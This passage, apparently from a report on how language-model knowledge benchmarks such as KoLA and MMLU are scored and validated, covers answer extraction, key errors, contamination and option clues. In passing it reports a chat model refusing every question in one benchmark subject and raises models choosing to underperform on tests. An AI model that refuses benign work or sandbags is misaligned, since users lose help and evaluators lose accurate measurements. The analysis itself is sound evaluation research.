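The second season covered 28 models, all of them now several generations old. GPT-4 came first overall and led on memorization, understanding and applying. GPT-3.5-turbo came second, and the largest InstructGPT model came third but led on creating. Open-source models as a group scored below average. Yu and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have harmed memorization, an instance of the alignment tax.

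The KoLA paper reports that the gap between old and new material was wider at the two lower levels than at the two higher ones. The following figures are averages of the published scores and compare each new task with the old task or tasks that share its mean.

| Level | Old material | New material | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 32.3 | 24.1 | 8.2 |
| Understanding | 32.6 | 27.7 | 4.9 |
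| Applying | 31.6 | 27.5 | 4.1 |
| Creating | 30.4 | 28.8 | 1.6 |

Yu and colleagues suggest that the narrower gap at higher levels may reflect an ability to generalise beyond the training data. A simpler explanation is that the tasks depend on new facts to different degrees. Memorization tasks require the model to recall the new fact, whereas understanding tasks include the answer in the text, and the fact missing from an applying task may be years old. On creating tasks, half the models scored higher on recent articles than on Wikipedia, which is hard to attribute to knowledge of recent events.

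Even the gap between old and new facts in memorization varies by season. In the first season, the nine best models at memorization all scored higher on new facts than on facts about frequently mentioned entities. GPT-4's F1 on new facts fell from 26.0% in that season to 12.7% in the second. Yu and colleagues warn that scores on new data need not be lower, because the two sources contain different kinds of questions. The gap therefore reflects both the age of the facts and their difficulty, and we cannot separate the two using one season's results.

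Chance adds to the problem, because most tasks have only about 100 items. The new applying task in the first season had 49. GPT-4 answered 18 of them exactly right (36.7%), and the 95% confidence interval for that score runs from about 23% to 50%. Results on this task also changed far more between seasons than sampling error can explain. Tulu, an open model with 7 billion parameters, rose from zero to an F1 of 38.3%, while the largest InstructGPT fell from 32.6% to 7.2%. Tulu's knowledge can hardly have changed that much in a few months, so the cause is more likely a difference in the questions or in how well its answers fitted the required format.

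On the task of extracting relations from recent articles, 21 of the 27 models with a result received the lowest score, 25.0, which corresponds to finding no correct relations. The task therefore cannot rank these 21 models. Shared lowest scores also narrow the average gap between old and new material at the understanding level, because ten of the 24 models with results on both tasks scored zero on both.

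A score of zero does not necessarily mean that a model lacks the knowledge. One understanding task asks whether a statement about a concept is true or false, so random guessing would get about half the answers right. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 79%, but 13 of the 28 models scored zero. Yu and colleagues recorded a failure when a model gave no reasonable answer to more than 90% of the items, and these models evidently gave no usable "true" or "false". Most were base models, but one was Llama 2-chat, which Meta had trained to converse with users. On tasks like this, KoLA partly measures whether a model follows the required format.

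The same problem affects what Yu and colleagues infer about the levels. They found that models that ranked high on memorization also tended to rank high on the concept tasks and most of the applying tasks, and they conclude that these abilities rely heavily on memory. This is plausible for questions such as the one about the winter carnival. But a model that follows instructions well scores higher on all of these tasks, which alone could produce much of the correlation.

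### After the second season

Yu and colleagues planned to run four more seasons after the first, over about a year. THU-KEG (2023), the Tsinghua University research group that hosts KoLA, announced the first results on 31 May 2023 and invited models for the second season in June. There appear to be no published results from a third season. Cost was probably not the main obstacle, as neither of the first two seasons cost more than $1,600.

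Without new seasons, KoLA loses much of what distinguishes it from a fixed exam. The training data of a 2026 model may well include the 2023 news articles behind the questions, in which case its score on the "new" tasks would reflect ordinary recall.

Other researchers have since tried to keep tests current with less manual work. *EvoWiki* is a dataset that updates automatically and sorts knowledge into stable, evolved and uncharted states. Testers can therefore check separately whether a model has kept an unchanged fact and whether it has replaced an outdated one. KoLA's division into old and new does not make this distinction. *LLMEval-3* (2025) describes another changing test, which its developers used to rank nearly 50 models over 20 months.

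### MMLU and KoLA compared

MMLU has far more questions and an absolute scale, so it is better for detecting a small loss of knowledge after alignment training. KoLA is more useful for finding which kinds of task a model fails at, as long as the reader looks at the raw results and checks that the model answered in the right format.

| | MMLU | KoLA |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Measure how broadly a model has learned from pretraining | Separate recalling, understanding, applying and creating knowledge |
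| Content | 57 academic and professional subjects, with 14,079 test questions | 19 tasks on entities, concepts and events, most with about 100 items |
| Answer format | One of four options | Mostly names, phrases or structured lists, with a few choices from options and two story continuations |
| Freshness | Fixed since 2020 | Wikipedia plus recent articles, apparently not renewed since the second season in 2023 |
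| Scoring | Percentage of correct answers | Position relative to the other models entered, on a scale from 0 to 100, with raw results published separately |
| What it can diagnose | Weak subjects, and loss of knowledge when the same model takes the test before and after further training | Weak levels and difficulty with new material, though small samples and formatting failures blur both |

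## How a model's answer becomes a score

Many models got zero on KoLA's true-or-false task because their replies were unusable. MMLU's original scoring method avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D, so every model has an answer, whatever it would have written. Testers have since marked the same questions in at least two other ways, and the choice of method can change a model's score by more than ten points.

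### One question marked three ways

Suppose a question asks what causes the seasons on Earth, and the answer key lists B as correct. The probabilities in the table are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Option | Letter | Full text | Average per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Changes in Earth's distance from the Sun | 0.12 | 0.0006 | 0.35 |
| B. The tilt of Earth's axis | 0.09 | 0.0102 | 0.40 |
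| C. Sunspots | 0.04 | 0.0200 | 0.02 |
| D. The Moon's gravity | 0.03 | 0.0080 | 0.20 |

Letter scoring picks A, the letter with the highest probability, and the model gets no point. The probabilities of the four letters add up to only 0.28, because this model's most likely next token is "The", the start of a sentence.

Text scoring multiplies the probabilities of the words in each option. It picks C, mainly because "Sunspots" is a single word and each further word multiplies the total by a number below 1. To correct for length, some testers average the logarithms of the probabilities:

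score = (1/T) × Σ log P(xₜ | question, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens in the option and xₜ is the token at position t. The last column of the table shows the same average converted back to a probability, and it favours B. This formula comes from *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025). The plain total favours short answers, as "Sunspots" shows, although the paper justifies the formula as a way to stop long answers gaining an unfair advantage.

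In generated-answer scoring, the model writes a response and a program extracts the answer from it. If the model writes "The seasons come from the tilt of Earth's axis, so the answer is B", the program extracts the B and awards the point. If the model had stopped after "axis", a program that looks for a letter would have found none, and the model would probably have received no point for a correct answer.

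### Why the method matters more for aligned models

Letter scoring made sense for base models. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024, a different team from MMLU-Pro's) explains that a base model follows instructions so poorly that its written reply is often impossible to interpret. Comparing the probabilities of the options was the practical way to get an answer.

An aligned model answering in words may open with "Sure", reason for several paragraphs first, or decline to answer. The letter probabilities at the start of the reply then compare letters the model was unlikely to write there. The aligned version of Google's Gemma 7B, for example, usually began by repeating the word "Answer:", so its first token was usually not an answer letter. It scored 30.2% on MMLU by first-token probabilities and 50.8% by its written answers. Reading a later token made its answers only slightly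 more consistent.

### How often the methods disagree

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), by several of the same researchers, measured the mismatch question by question. The researchers told six instruction-tuned models to reply with a single letter and presented each question ten times with the options shuffled. A trained classifier identified the answer in each written reply. For Mixtral 8x7B, the letter with the highest probability differed from the written answer on 9.0% of MMLU questions, and the two methods gave almost the same accuracy. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-chat, they differed on 51.4% of questions, and accuracy was 34.9% by letter probability and 41.0% by written answer.

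Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024), in *Beyond Probabilities*, compared all three methods on ten base and aligned models, without solved examples in the prompt. They defined agreement as the share of questions on which a probability method picked the same option as the written answer. For letter scoring on MMLU, agreement ranged from 84.5% for the largest Llama 2-chat to 25.2% for the smallest LLaMA-1, about the rate expected from two independent random guesses. Text scoring agreed with the written answers less often than letter scoring did in seven of the ten models, but was more accurate in all ten.

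In one of their examples, from Moral Scenarios, the model had to judge whether it was wrong to brake hard to avoid a ball and whether it was wrong to teach one's children the xylophone. Both probability methods picked the option that only the xylophone lessons were wrong, while the model's written answer was that only the braking was wrong. Both answers are incorrect because neither act is wrong.

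The two studies give different agreement rates for the same models. For the smallest Llama 2-chat, Lyu and colleagues found 81.4% agreement, whereas *My Answer is C* implies 48.6%. For Mistral's 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, the first study found 39.2% and the second at least 84.9%. Lyu and colleagues ended the prompt with "The correct answer is", while the other team asked for a single letter, so agreement depends on the prompt as well as the model.

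Knowing the answer and identifying the letter that labels it are also separate abilities. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested three sizes of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind base model, on MMLU with five solved examples in the prompt.

| Parameters | Letter scoring | Text scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
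| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The middle model scores at about chance when graded on the letter it picks, but above chance when graded on the text of the answers. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that it has some of the knowledge but cannot match an answer to its label. To check, they gave the models a task that required no factual knowledge, in which they had to pick the letter of the option containing a given random token. Only the largest model scored above chance on this task.

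### The Hugging Face leaderboard in 2023

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the scoring code. The company ran eight base models through three scoring programs, each with five solved examples in the prompt. MMLU's original code compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters. HELM, from Stanford University, had the model produce a letter and marked any output other than the correct letter wrong. The harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research laboratory, compared the probabilities of the options' full texts.

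| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Falcon-40B beat LLaMA-65B on the harness but lost to it on the original code and HELM. The prompts also differed slightly (the harness left out the line naming the subject), so the scoring method may not explain the whole gap between the harness scores and the others. But the original code and HELM also used different prompts, and their scores were never more than 2.4 points apart.

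Text scoring lowered the strong models' scores here and raised the weak ones', as it did for Chinchilla. But Lyu and colleagues found that it raised even the score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into another.

EleutherAI changed its code to match the original, and Hugging Face began rescoring the models. About a year later, Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard for other reasons. Its article *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* cites saturation and contamination.

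### The order of the options

Some models tend to pick a particular letter, often A, so moving the right answer can change whether they find it. *Look at the Text* measured this by asking the same questions with the options in different orders and computing the entropy of the answers:

H = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a)

P(a) is the share of runs in which the model chose answer a. Entropy is 0 if the model always chooses the same answer and 1 if it splits evenly between two. For the smallest Llama 2-chat, entropy was 1.04 when measured from letter probabilities and 0.68 when measured from written answers. The corresponding values were 0.87 and 0.56 for Gemma, and 0.52 by both methods for Mistral. Changing the order had a larger effect than typing errors or swapped words.

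Newer models still have this problem. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, tested 13 open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, including several reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They built 1,000 questions out of random words and picked a "correct" option at random, so guessing would score about 25% on average. Then they moved the correct option to the same position in every question and in the five solved examples. Some models scored above 95%, and no model averaged less than 40%. OpenAI's gpt-oss mentioned the pattern in its written reasoning.

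An ordinary exam spreads its right answers over all positions, so models have no such pattern to copy. But Nowak and colleagues also moved the answers in MMLU-Pro, and many models scored highest with the original order and substantially lower with the others. Replacing the letters with dashes and asking for the full answer text cut the variance in accuracy to about a third of its original value across five tests, but made almost no difference on average on MMLU-Pro.

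### Extracting answers from reasoning models

A reasoning model gives its answer at the end of its reply, so letter scoring at the start is of little use, and the tester needs a rule for finding the answer. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied different rules to five open reasoning models in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*. The table gives their MMLU-Pro results for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.

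| How the tester finds the answer | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase, such as "The answer is" | 15.3% | 15.7% |
| A letter in brackets | 47.2% | 47.1% |
| A format that the prompt asks for | 52.6% | 45.8% |
| The last single capital letter | 66.8% | 62.0% |
| A wide range of phrases | 68.4% | 64.2% |
| The EleutherAI harness's own MMLU-Pro rule | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| A second request to the model | 77.0% | 72.0% |

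The first five rules were designed for MMLU, so some of the spread may come from using them on a different test. But the choice of rule changed the ranking on MMLU itself, where the smallest Qwen3 model came first under the strictest rule.

The last row is the researchers' own proposal. They send the model a second request containing the question and its earlier reasoning, followed by "Answer:", and compare the probabilities of the answer letters. On MMLU this raised Qwen3-32B's score from 82.1% under its best rule to 87.1%. When people checked 300 replies on which the two approaches disagreed, they agreed with the second request's result far more often. Some of the gain, however, came from giving the model another chance to answer, since between 2.8% and 6.8% of the replies had ended before the reasoning was complete.

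A score below chance can indicate an extraction failure. Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs* that LLaMAntino-3, an Italian version of Llama 3, scored 21.2% on MMLU with written reasoning, but between 57% and 74% on the four parts of MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the same test. They attribute the low score to formatting. They describe the extraction rule as strict in the text but flexible in the table, so it is unclear which rule failed.

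Testers still use very different methods. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) limits replies to one token and compares letter probabilities. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) applies five text patterns, then has GPT-4o-mini identify the chosen letter, and falls back on the patterns if that fails. A model handles unusual wording better than text patterns do, but it can also make mistakes. Jo and colleagues left commercial models to future work, so their figures don't show how much extraction affects the leading assistants.

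### Refusals and unreadable answers

Suppose an aligned model refuses 10 of 100 questions and answers 72 of the other 90 correctly. Its score depends on how the tester counts the refusals.

| Treatment of the ten refusals | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 72% |
| Pick one of four options at random | 74.5% on average |
| Leave them out | 80% |

Papers differ in how they treat answers that a program cannot read. Jo and colleagues count them as wrong, while Nowak and colleagues describe choosing an option at random as the standard fallback. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) excludes them from accuracy and separately reports how often extraction succeeded. Sassella and colleagues had their program skip questions that a cloud provider's safety filter blocked before GPT-5 nano could answer.

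Letter scoring hides refusals, since one of the four letters always has the highest probability. *My Answer is C* reports that the smallest Llama 2-chat refused every question in Moral Scenarios. Scored on its written answers, the model gets zero on that subject, while a base model that guessed would get about a quarter of the questions right. The zero is a fair measure of what a user would receive, but it does not measure what the model knows. Some schemes deduct marks for wrong answers, so a refusal scores higher than a wrong guess, but ordinary accuracy gives both zero.

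These choices affect any measurement of how alignment training changed a model. The figures from Lyu and colleagues let us compare four base models with their aligned versions. Each entry is the change in MMLU accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Written answer | Letter | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | +7.4 | +9.5 | +4.7 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | +5.3 | +3.9 | +0.9 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | −2.5 | −3.5 | −4.1 |
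| Mistral, 7 billion | −5.6 | −2.3 | −6.2 |

The scoring methods agree on the direction of each change but not on its size, and comparing scores from different methods can reverse the direction. When both versions of the smallest Llama 2 were scored by written answers, the chat version scored 7.4 points higher than the base model, though much of that gain may come from a better ability to give a readable answer. Comparing the base model's full-text score of 41.6% with the chat version's written-answer score of 40.0% would instead suggest a small loss.

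### What fixed public harnesses solve

One response to these problems is for everyone to use the same public code. Mai and Liang (2024) argue for this in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, using a comparison Google made between Gemini Ultra and GPT-4. Gemini Ultra's 90.0% came from an elaborate reasoning method, while GPT-4's score came from an ordinary five-example prompt. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with the ordinary prompt.

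Mai and Liang tested every model on all 57 subjects with the same solved examples and published every prompt and reply. Their scores differed from the developers' by up to 5.0 points. All eight closed commercial models did worse than their developers had reported, including GPT-4, which scored 82.4% rather than 86.4%. Of the 17 openly released models, 13 did slightly better. Developers of closed models may have chosen prompts that suited their models, or a terse exam prompt may suit chat models less well. The results are consistent with either explanation.

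A shared harness makes scores reproducible and rules out the kind of comparison Google made, but one procedure does not suit every model equally well. Claude 3 replied to the standard prompt in full sentences, so Mai and Liang had to add an instruction to answer with a single letter. They also could not use letter probabilities, because some companies' interfaces do not provide them. The low scores that Jo and colleagues got from strict extraction came from rules adapted from a public harness, so the same rule can misread some models' answers far more often than others'.

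A developer comparing a model before and after alignment training would do better to score both versions by letter and by written answer, and to report refusals and unreadable replies separately. If the written score falls while the letter score stays the same, the model has probably kept the knowledge but changed how it replies.

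## What must hold for a score to show knowledge

Suppose a tester reads every reply correctly and reports that a model scored 88% on MMLU. It is natural to conclude that the model knows most of what students learn in the 57 subjects. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The answer key is right.
2. A right answer comes from knowing it.
3. The model did not see the questions in training.
4. The questions represent the subjects.

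If any of these conditions fails, the test loses some construct validity, the degree to which it measures what people use it to measure. Consistent scores are not enough for validity. An exam on Chinese history written in French might rank the same candidates in the same order every time, but the ranking would partly reflect how well they read French.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) is a systematic review of construct validity in which 29 experts assessed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring weaknesses in how the benchmarks define what they measure, choose tasks and score answers. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. A benchmark can still be valid when the case for it is poorly argued, so the premises have to be checked for MMLU itself.

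### Premise 1: the answer key is right

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, checked MMLU's answer key by hand. Fourteen experts re-examined 100 questions from each subject, tracing them to their original sources where possible. More than 9% of the resulting 5,700 questions, called MMLU-Redux, contained an error. That figure weights all subjects equally, whatever their size, and the estimate for MMLU as a whole is 6.49%.

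Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57 of its 100 sampled questions. The answer key was wrong for about a third of the sample, including some questions as simple as what a pandemic is. Some College Chemistry questions were missing their last option because part of the question had become option A. One Econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that the test-taker cannot see. In one Formal Logic question, (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C is marked correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C is marked wrong, although the two are equivalent.

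Some faulty questions have a wrong answer key, while others are unclear, have several right answers, or have none. A model can often earn the point on an unclear question by guessing what the examiner meant, but a model that knows the answer loses the point when the key is wrong.

Faulty questions mostly lower a strong model's score. If 6.5% of questions are faulty and the model matches the key on a quarter of them, a model that scores 88% overall got about 92% of the sound questions right. A model that only guesses gets 25% with or without the faulty questions, so they also narrow the gap between strong and weak models.

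Gema and colleagues report that the errors change rankings too. In Virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth to joint first among ten models when only sound questions counted. They overstate this as a rise from 16th to first, because they compare a rank on a leaderboard of more than 50 models with a rank among the ten. Only 43 sound questions remained, and the highest and lowest of the ten scores, 93% and 86%, differ by three questions.

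GPT-4's reported score in Human Sexuality fell from 91% to 43% when only the sound questions were counted. Removing faulty questions could lower the score that much only if more than 80% of the subject's questions were faulty, so refusals or unreadable answers are a more likely explanation.

Checking all of MMLU by hand would be expensive, and a cheaper approach is to look for errors in the pattern of models' answers. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question. The probability that a model matches the key is

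P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, as it does in reward models. A very weak model matches the answer key with probability c, and a very strong one with probability d.

On a sound question, d is close to 1. If the key is wrong, strong models tend to agree on the true answer and miss the key, which pulls d towards 0. For a question with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.25, as ability rises from −2 to 2, the probability of matching the key rises from 0.34 to 0.91 if d is 1, but falls from 0.22 to 0.03 if d is 0. Land and Bikel fit the model to every question with d = 1 and with d = 0, and flag the questions where d = 0 fits better.

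They used the answers of 114 models to seven benchmarks to find suspicious items. GPT-5.4, after weighing the judgments of several strong models, judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabelled. Both the detector and the check depend on strong models being right when they agree, so a mistake they all share would look like an error in the answer key. Counting how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key did almost as well, at 91.5%.

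The seven benchmarks did not include MMLU, so this work gives no new error rate for it. However, Land and Bikel found that errors in MMLU-Pro's answer key had passed unchanged into later benchmarks, so correcting the original test does not correct the later ones.

### Premise 2: a right answer comes from knowing it

A model can choose the right answer without knowing it, either by guessing blindly or by using clues in the options. Researchers test for such clues by showing the model the options without the question.

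Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options without seeing the question. On questions outside its training set, it reached 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is about 10%. Language models wrote many of MMLU-Pro's wrong options, which may make them easier to tell apart from the right ones. Before this training, the same model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro without the questions. The 41% therefore shows how much information the options contain, but an ordinary model may not use all of it.

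Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer options, without any such training. Six of them, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 Mini, scored between 39% and 49% on a sample of 1,000 MMLU questions.

Some of this success came from superficial clues. In one school science question, the test-taker must pick an example of an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat, from a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle, which was wrong.

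But models given only the answer options often tried to work out the missing question. When they did this on MMLU and chose the right option, their guess had the same meaning as the real question 77% of the time, compared with 13% when they chose a wrong one. A medical student who sees four drug names and realises the question must be about blood pressure is using medical knowledge. Balepur and colleagues therefore argue that success without the question is not always a flaw. Their evidence is the models' written reasoning, which may not show how the models chose, and they cannot rule out that some models remembered the questions.

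Suppose a model scores 88% on a test and 45% when it sees only the answer options. If it knows a share k of the answers and gets 45% of the rest from the options, its score is k + 0.45(1 − k), so k is 78%. About 10 of its 88 points then come from the options, not 45. If it instead guesses blindly among four options on the rest, k is 84%. The true figure for k is probably between the two, because some of the options-only success comes from questions the model could have answered anyway.

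A more direct test is to ask the same questions with and without options. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, did this with 27 models and 15 benchmarks, including MMLU. They measure the advantage of having k options as

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

A_MC is accuracy with answer options, and A_FT is accuracy with free answers. If a model has an A_FT of 60% and guesses blindly at the rest, its A_MC should be 70% with four options. If its A_MC is actually 90%, then E, the difference between the actual and expected scores, is 20 percentage points.

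Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with answer options than without them, and the difference was larger for reasoning models. Working out a rough answer and picking the nearest option accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them.

These figures probably exaggerate the gap in knowledge. A program graded the free answers and accepted only equivalent numbers or expressions, so it may have rejected some correct answers. It could grade only questions with short, easily checked answers, which excludes much of law or history. Raman and colleagues found that multiple choice remained a good proxy for free answers if the model did all its reasoning before it was given the options.

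Chandak and colleagues had a language model compare each free answer with the reference answer, allowing for different wording. On competition mathematics, they measured how well this method and multiple choice agreed with the true verdicts, using Scott's π, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Answer matching reached 0.97 even with a small model as the marker, while multiple choice reached 0.26. Multiple choice mostly disagreed with the true verdicts when the tested model picked the right option but could not produce the answer itself.

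Removing the answer options also changed the rankings on MMLU-Pro. The open models Gemma 3 27B and R1-Distill Llama 70B fell, while some commercial chat models rose. A multiple-choice score may therefore understate how well a conversational model compares with others in ordinary use. But more than half of the original questions had to be dropped because they made no sense without options or had several right answers, and the remaining questions were mostly scientific and technical.

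Six commercial chatbots with web search ranked in the same order whether they chose from five options or answered freely. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, took questions from one day's BBC News reports and collected 850 pairs of answers. Accuracy was 86.9% with five options and about 70% to 71% with free answers, depending on which of three models marked them. The weakest chatbot lost 22 points and the strongest lost 11 to 13. The ranking may have held because the chatbots differed widely in accuracy to begin with.

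Answer options can also lower a score. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) reports that a small Gemma model judging how urgently patients need care was 55.0% accurate with options and 71.7% accurate in free text. Shuffling which letter went with which answer raised accuracy with options to 69.8%, so most of the gap came from the original pairing of letters and answers.

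*ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven models on six clinical cases, each in multiple-choice and free-answer formats. In 16 of the 42 comparisons, the model passed in one format and failed in the other. Ten of these passes were with free answers and six were with multiple choice. Six cases are too few to show which format is easier, but they do show that a pass in one format does not guarantee a pass in the other.

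Number-right scoring does not distinguish a lucky guess from a known answer, whatever the options are. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) borrows other scoring rules from education, including one in which a model lists every option it believes is wrong. Its score is the share of wrong options it rules out, or zero if it rules out the right one. On a four-option question, a model that correctly rules out two options scores 0.67, whereas under number-right scoring it gets 1 or 0 depending on its final guess. This rule changed the ranking of 31 models more than rewording the usual prompt did, which suggests that it measures something different from accuracy.

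### Premise 3: the model did not see the questions in training

MMLU's questions came from free websites, and the test has been public since 2020. Web text used to train a model may therefore include the questions, the answers or both.

A fact that someone learns from a past exam paper is still knowledge, but MMLU's questions are supposed to be a sample of much larger subjects. A student who has memorised an exam paper can get 88% on it while knowing little else about the subject.

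In *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested whether models had memorised MMLU questions by hiding one wrong option and asking the models to supply it. GPT-4 reproduced the exact text in 57% of cases and ChatGPT in 52%. Some missing options are easy to guess, such as the next number in a series, but a wrong answer can usually take many forms, so the result is strong evidence of contamination in those two models, which are now several generations old.

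Errors in the answer key offer another way to check for memorisation, because a model that knows a subject should disagree with a wrong key unless it has memorised it. Gema and colleagues found that models generally did worse on faulty questions, but did as well or better on them in Professional Law and Formal Logic. They suggest memorisation as a possible reason. The evidence from law is weak, because questions that don't say which country's law applies count as faulty, yet a model can assume US law and give the intended answer.

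Land and Bikel found that the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 agreed with wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Its training data may have included the test items, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to that kind of benchmark. This result came from tests of preferences, and reward models showed no such pattern on factual questions.

Test makers can also write new questions and keep them private. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) did so in *MMLU-CF* (short for "contamination-free"). They gathered questions from the web, reworded them, shuffled the options and replaced some options with "None of the other choices". They published 10,000 questions and withheld another 10,000. GPT-4o scored 73.4% on the withheld set, about 15 points less than on MMLU.

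Contamination may not explain all of those 15 points. The questions are different and may be harder, and the new option also makes a test harder. When Raman and colleagues replaced the right answer with an option like it in some questions, accuracy fell by 2 to 15 points. Comparing a new model's scores on the published and withheld halves is a cleaner test of contamination, if the halves are equally hard. A model that does much better on the published half was probably trained on it.

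A model cannot have memorised KoLA's fresh articles if they are newer than the model, but it can still infer or guess the answers. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots without web search scored 51% to 61% on questions from news that appeared after their training, well above the 20% expected by chance. With search, they scored 89% to 97%.

Some of the answers predated the news, such as the date when a Turkish district separated from its neighbour, and a model may have been able to guess others from the options.

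### Premise 4: the questions represent the subjects

A high score in Professional Law mostly shows knowledge of American law. Gema and colleagues point out that the law and accounting questions are based on US rules but don't specify this, and that a Virology question refers to "the Latino population" as if the reader were in the United States. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) found in *Global MMLU* that 28% of MMLU questions require culturally sensitive knowledge. Of those that require geographic knowledge, 84.9% concern North America or Europe.

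MMLU's American slant makes it a better test for an American user than for an Indian one. It overstates how much law a model trained mostly on American text knows, and it gives no credit for knowing Indian law well. Singh and colleagues also found that model rankings changed when they counted only the culturally sensitive questions.

Translating the questions makes the scores harder to interpret. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) compares ten models on MMMLU, OpenAI's translation of MMLU. With exact matching of answers, accuracy was 19.8 points higher on English questions than on Hindi ones. When a language model judged the same answers, the gap shrank to 3.8 points. If the judge was right, exact matching caused most of the apparent gap in knowledge.

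Equal average scores in two languages can also be misleading, because a model may answer different questions correctly in each. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested four models on 433 engineering questions in Persian and English. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the languages, yet each model got 13.6% to 19.6% of the questions right in only one of them. Some of these differences would probably appear even if a model took the test twice in the same language. Still, a single correct answer is weak evidence that a model knows a fact in every language.

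When chatbots search the web, a gap in scores between languages may not reflect the model's own knowledge at all. Suzgun and colleagues found 79% accuracy on Hindi news and 89% to 91% on news in the other five languages. They attribute much of the gap to searches that led to English sources with different details. The Hindi articles also covered more local topics, on which the chatbots did worse in every language.

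Knowing a subject involves recalling its facts and reasoning with them, and MMLU tests both in proportions that vary by subject. A model that learns facts more easily than procedures, as GPT-3 seemed to, might score well in a subject that depends on recall and badly in one that depends on calculation, even if it knows as much about the second. A single percentage for all 57 subjects hides this difference.

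The format also limits what the questions can cover. A multiple-choice law exam can test whether a candidate knows which rule applies to a case, but not whether they can draft a contract or find out which facts matter. Raman and colleagues cite an analysis of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, in which only 7.2% of requests resembled multiple-choice questions.

Human exams have the same limit, but examiners have long experience with how exam results relate to later work. People who can pick the right diagnosis from a list have usually also studied how to examine a patient. A model may have learned to pick the diagnosis without learning how to examine a patient, so comparing its score with those of human experts is less informative than it looks.

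Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on many others, a pattern known as the general ability factor, so an unrepresentative set of questions may still rank models sensibly on a broader subject. This is more useful for choosing between models than for finding out whether one model has mastered a particular country's tax law.

### Which failures raise scores, lower them or change rankings

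The table shows how each failure usually affects a strong model's score. An error changes the ranking of models only if it moves their scores by different amounts.

| Failure | Usual effect on the score | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | Lowers it, unless the model has memorised the key | Can reorder closely matched models, especially within one subject |
| Clues in the options | Raises it | Can change it, because some models make more use of the clues |
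| Blind guessing | Raises it | Little effect with thousands of questions |
| Awkward option layout or misread answers | Lowers it | Can change it substantially |
| Contamination | Raises it | Favours models that saw more of the test |
| Cultural or national slant | Raises or lowers it, depending on what the model learned | Can change it when models learned from different material |

If a model can choose to underperform, its score is at best a lower bound on what it knows.

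The mix of subjects can affect a ranking even when every answer is sound. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined leads on MMLU using results from Stanford's HELM program. Oh calls a lead fragile if it fails any of three checks. The leading model must win in more than 60% of subjects, its average lead must exceed 0.2 standard deviations of the subject-by-subject differences, and the lead must remain when up to a fifth of the subjects are removed.

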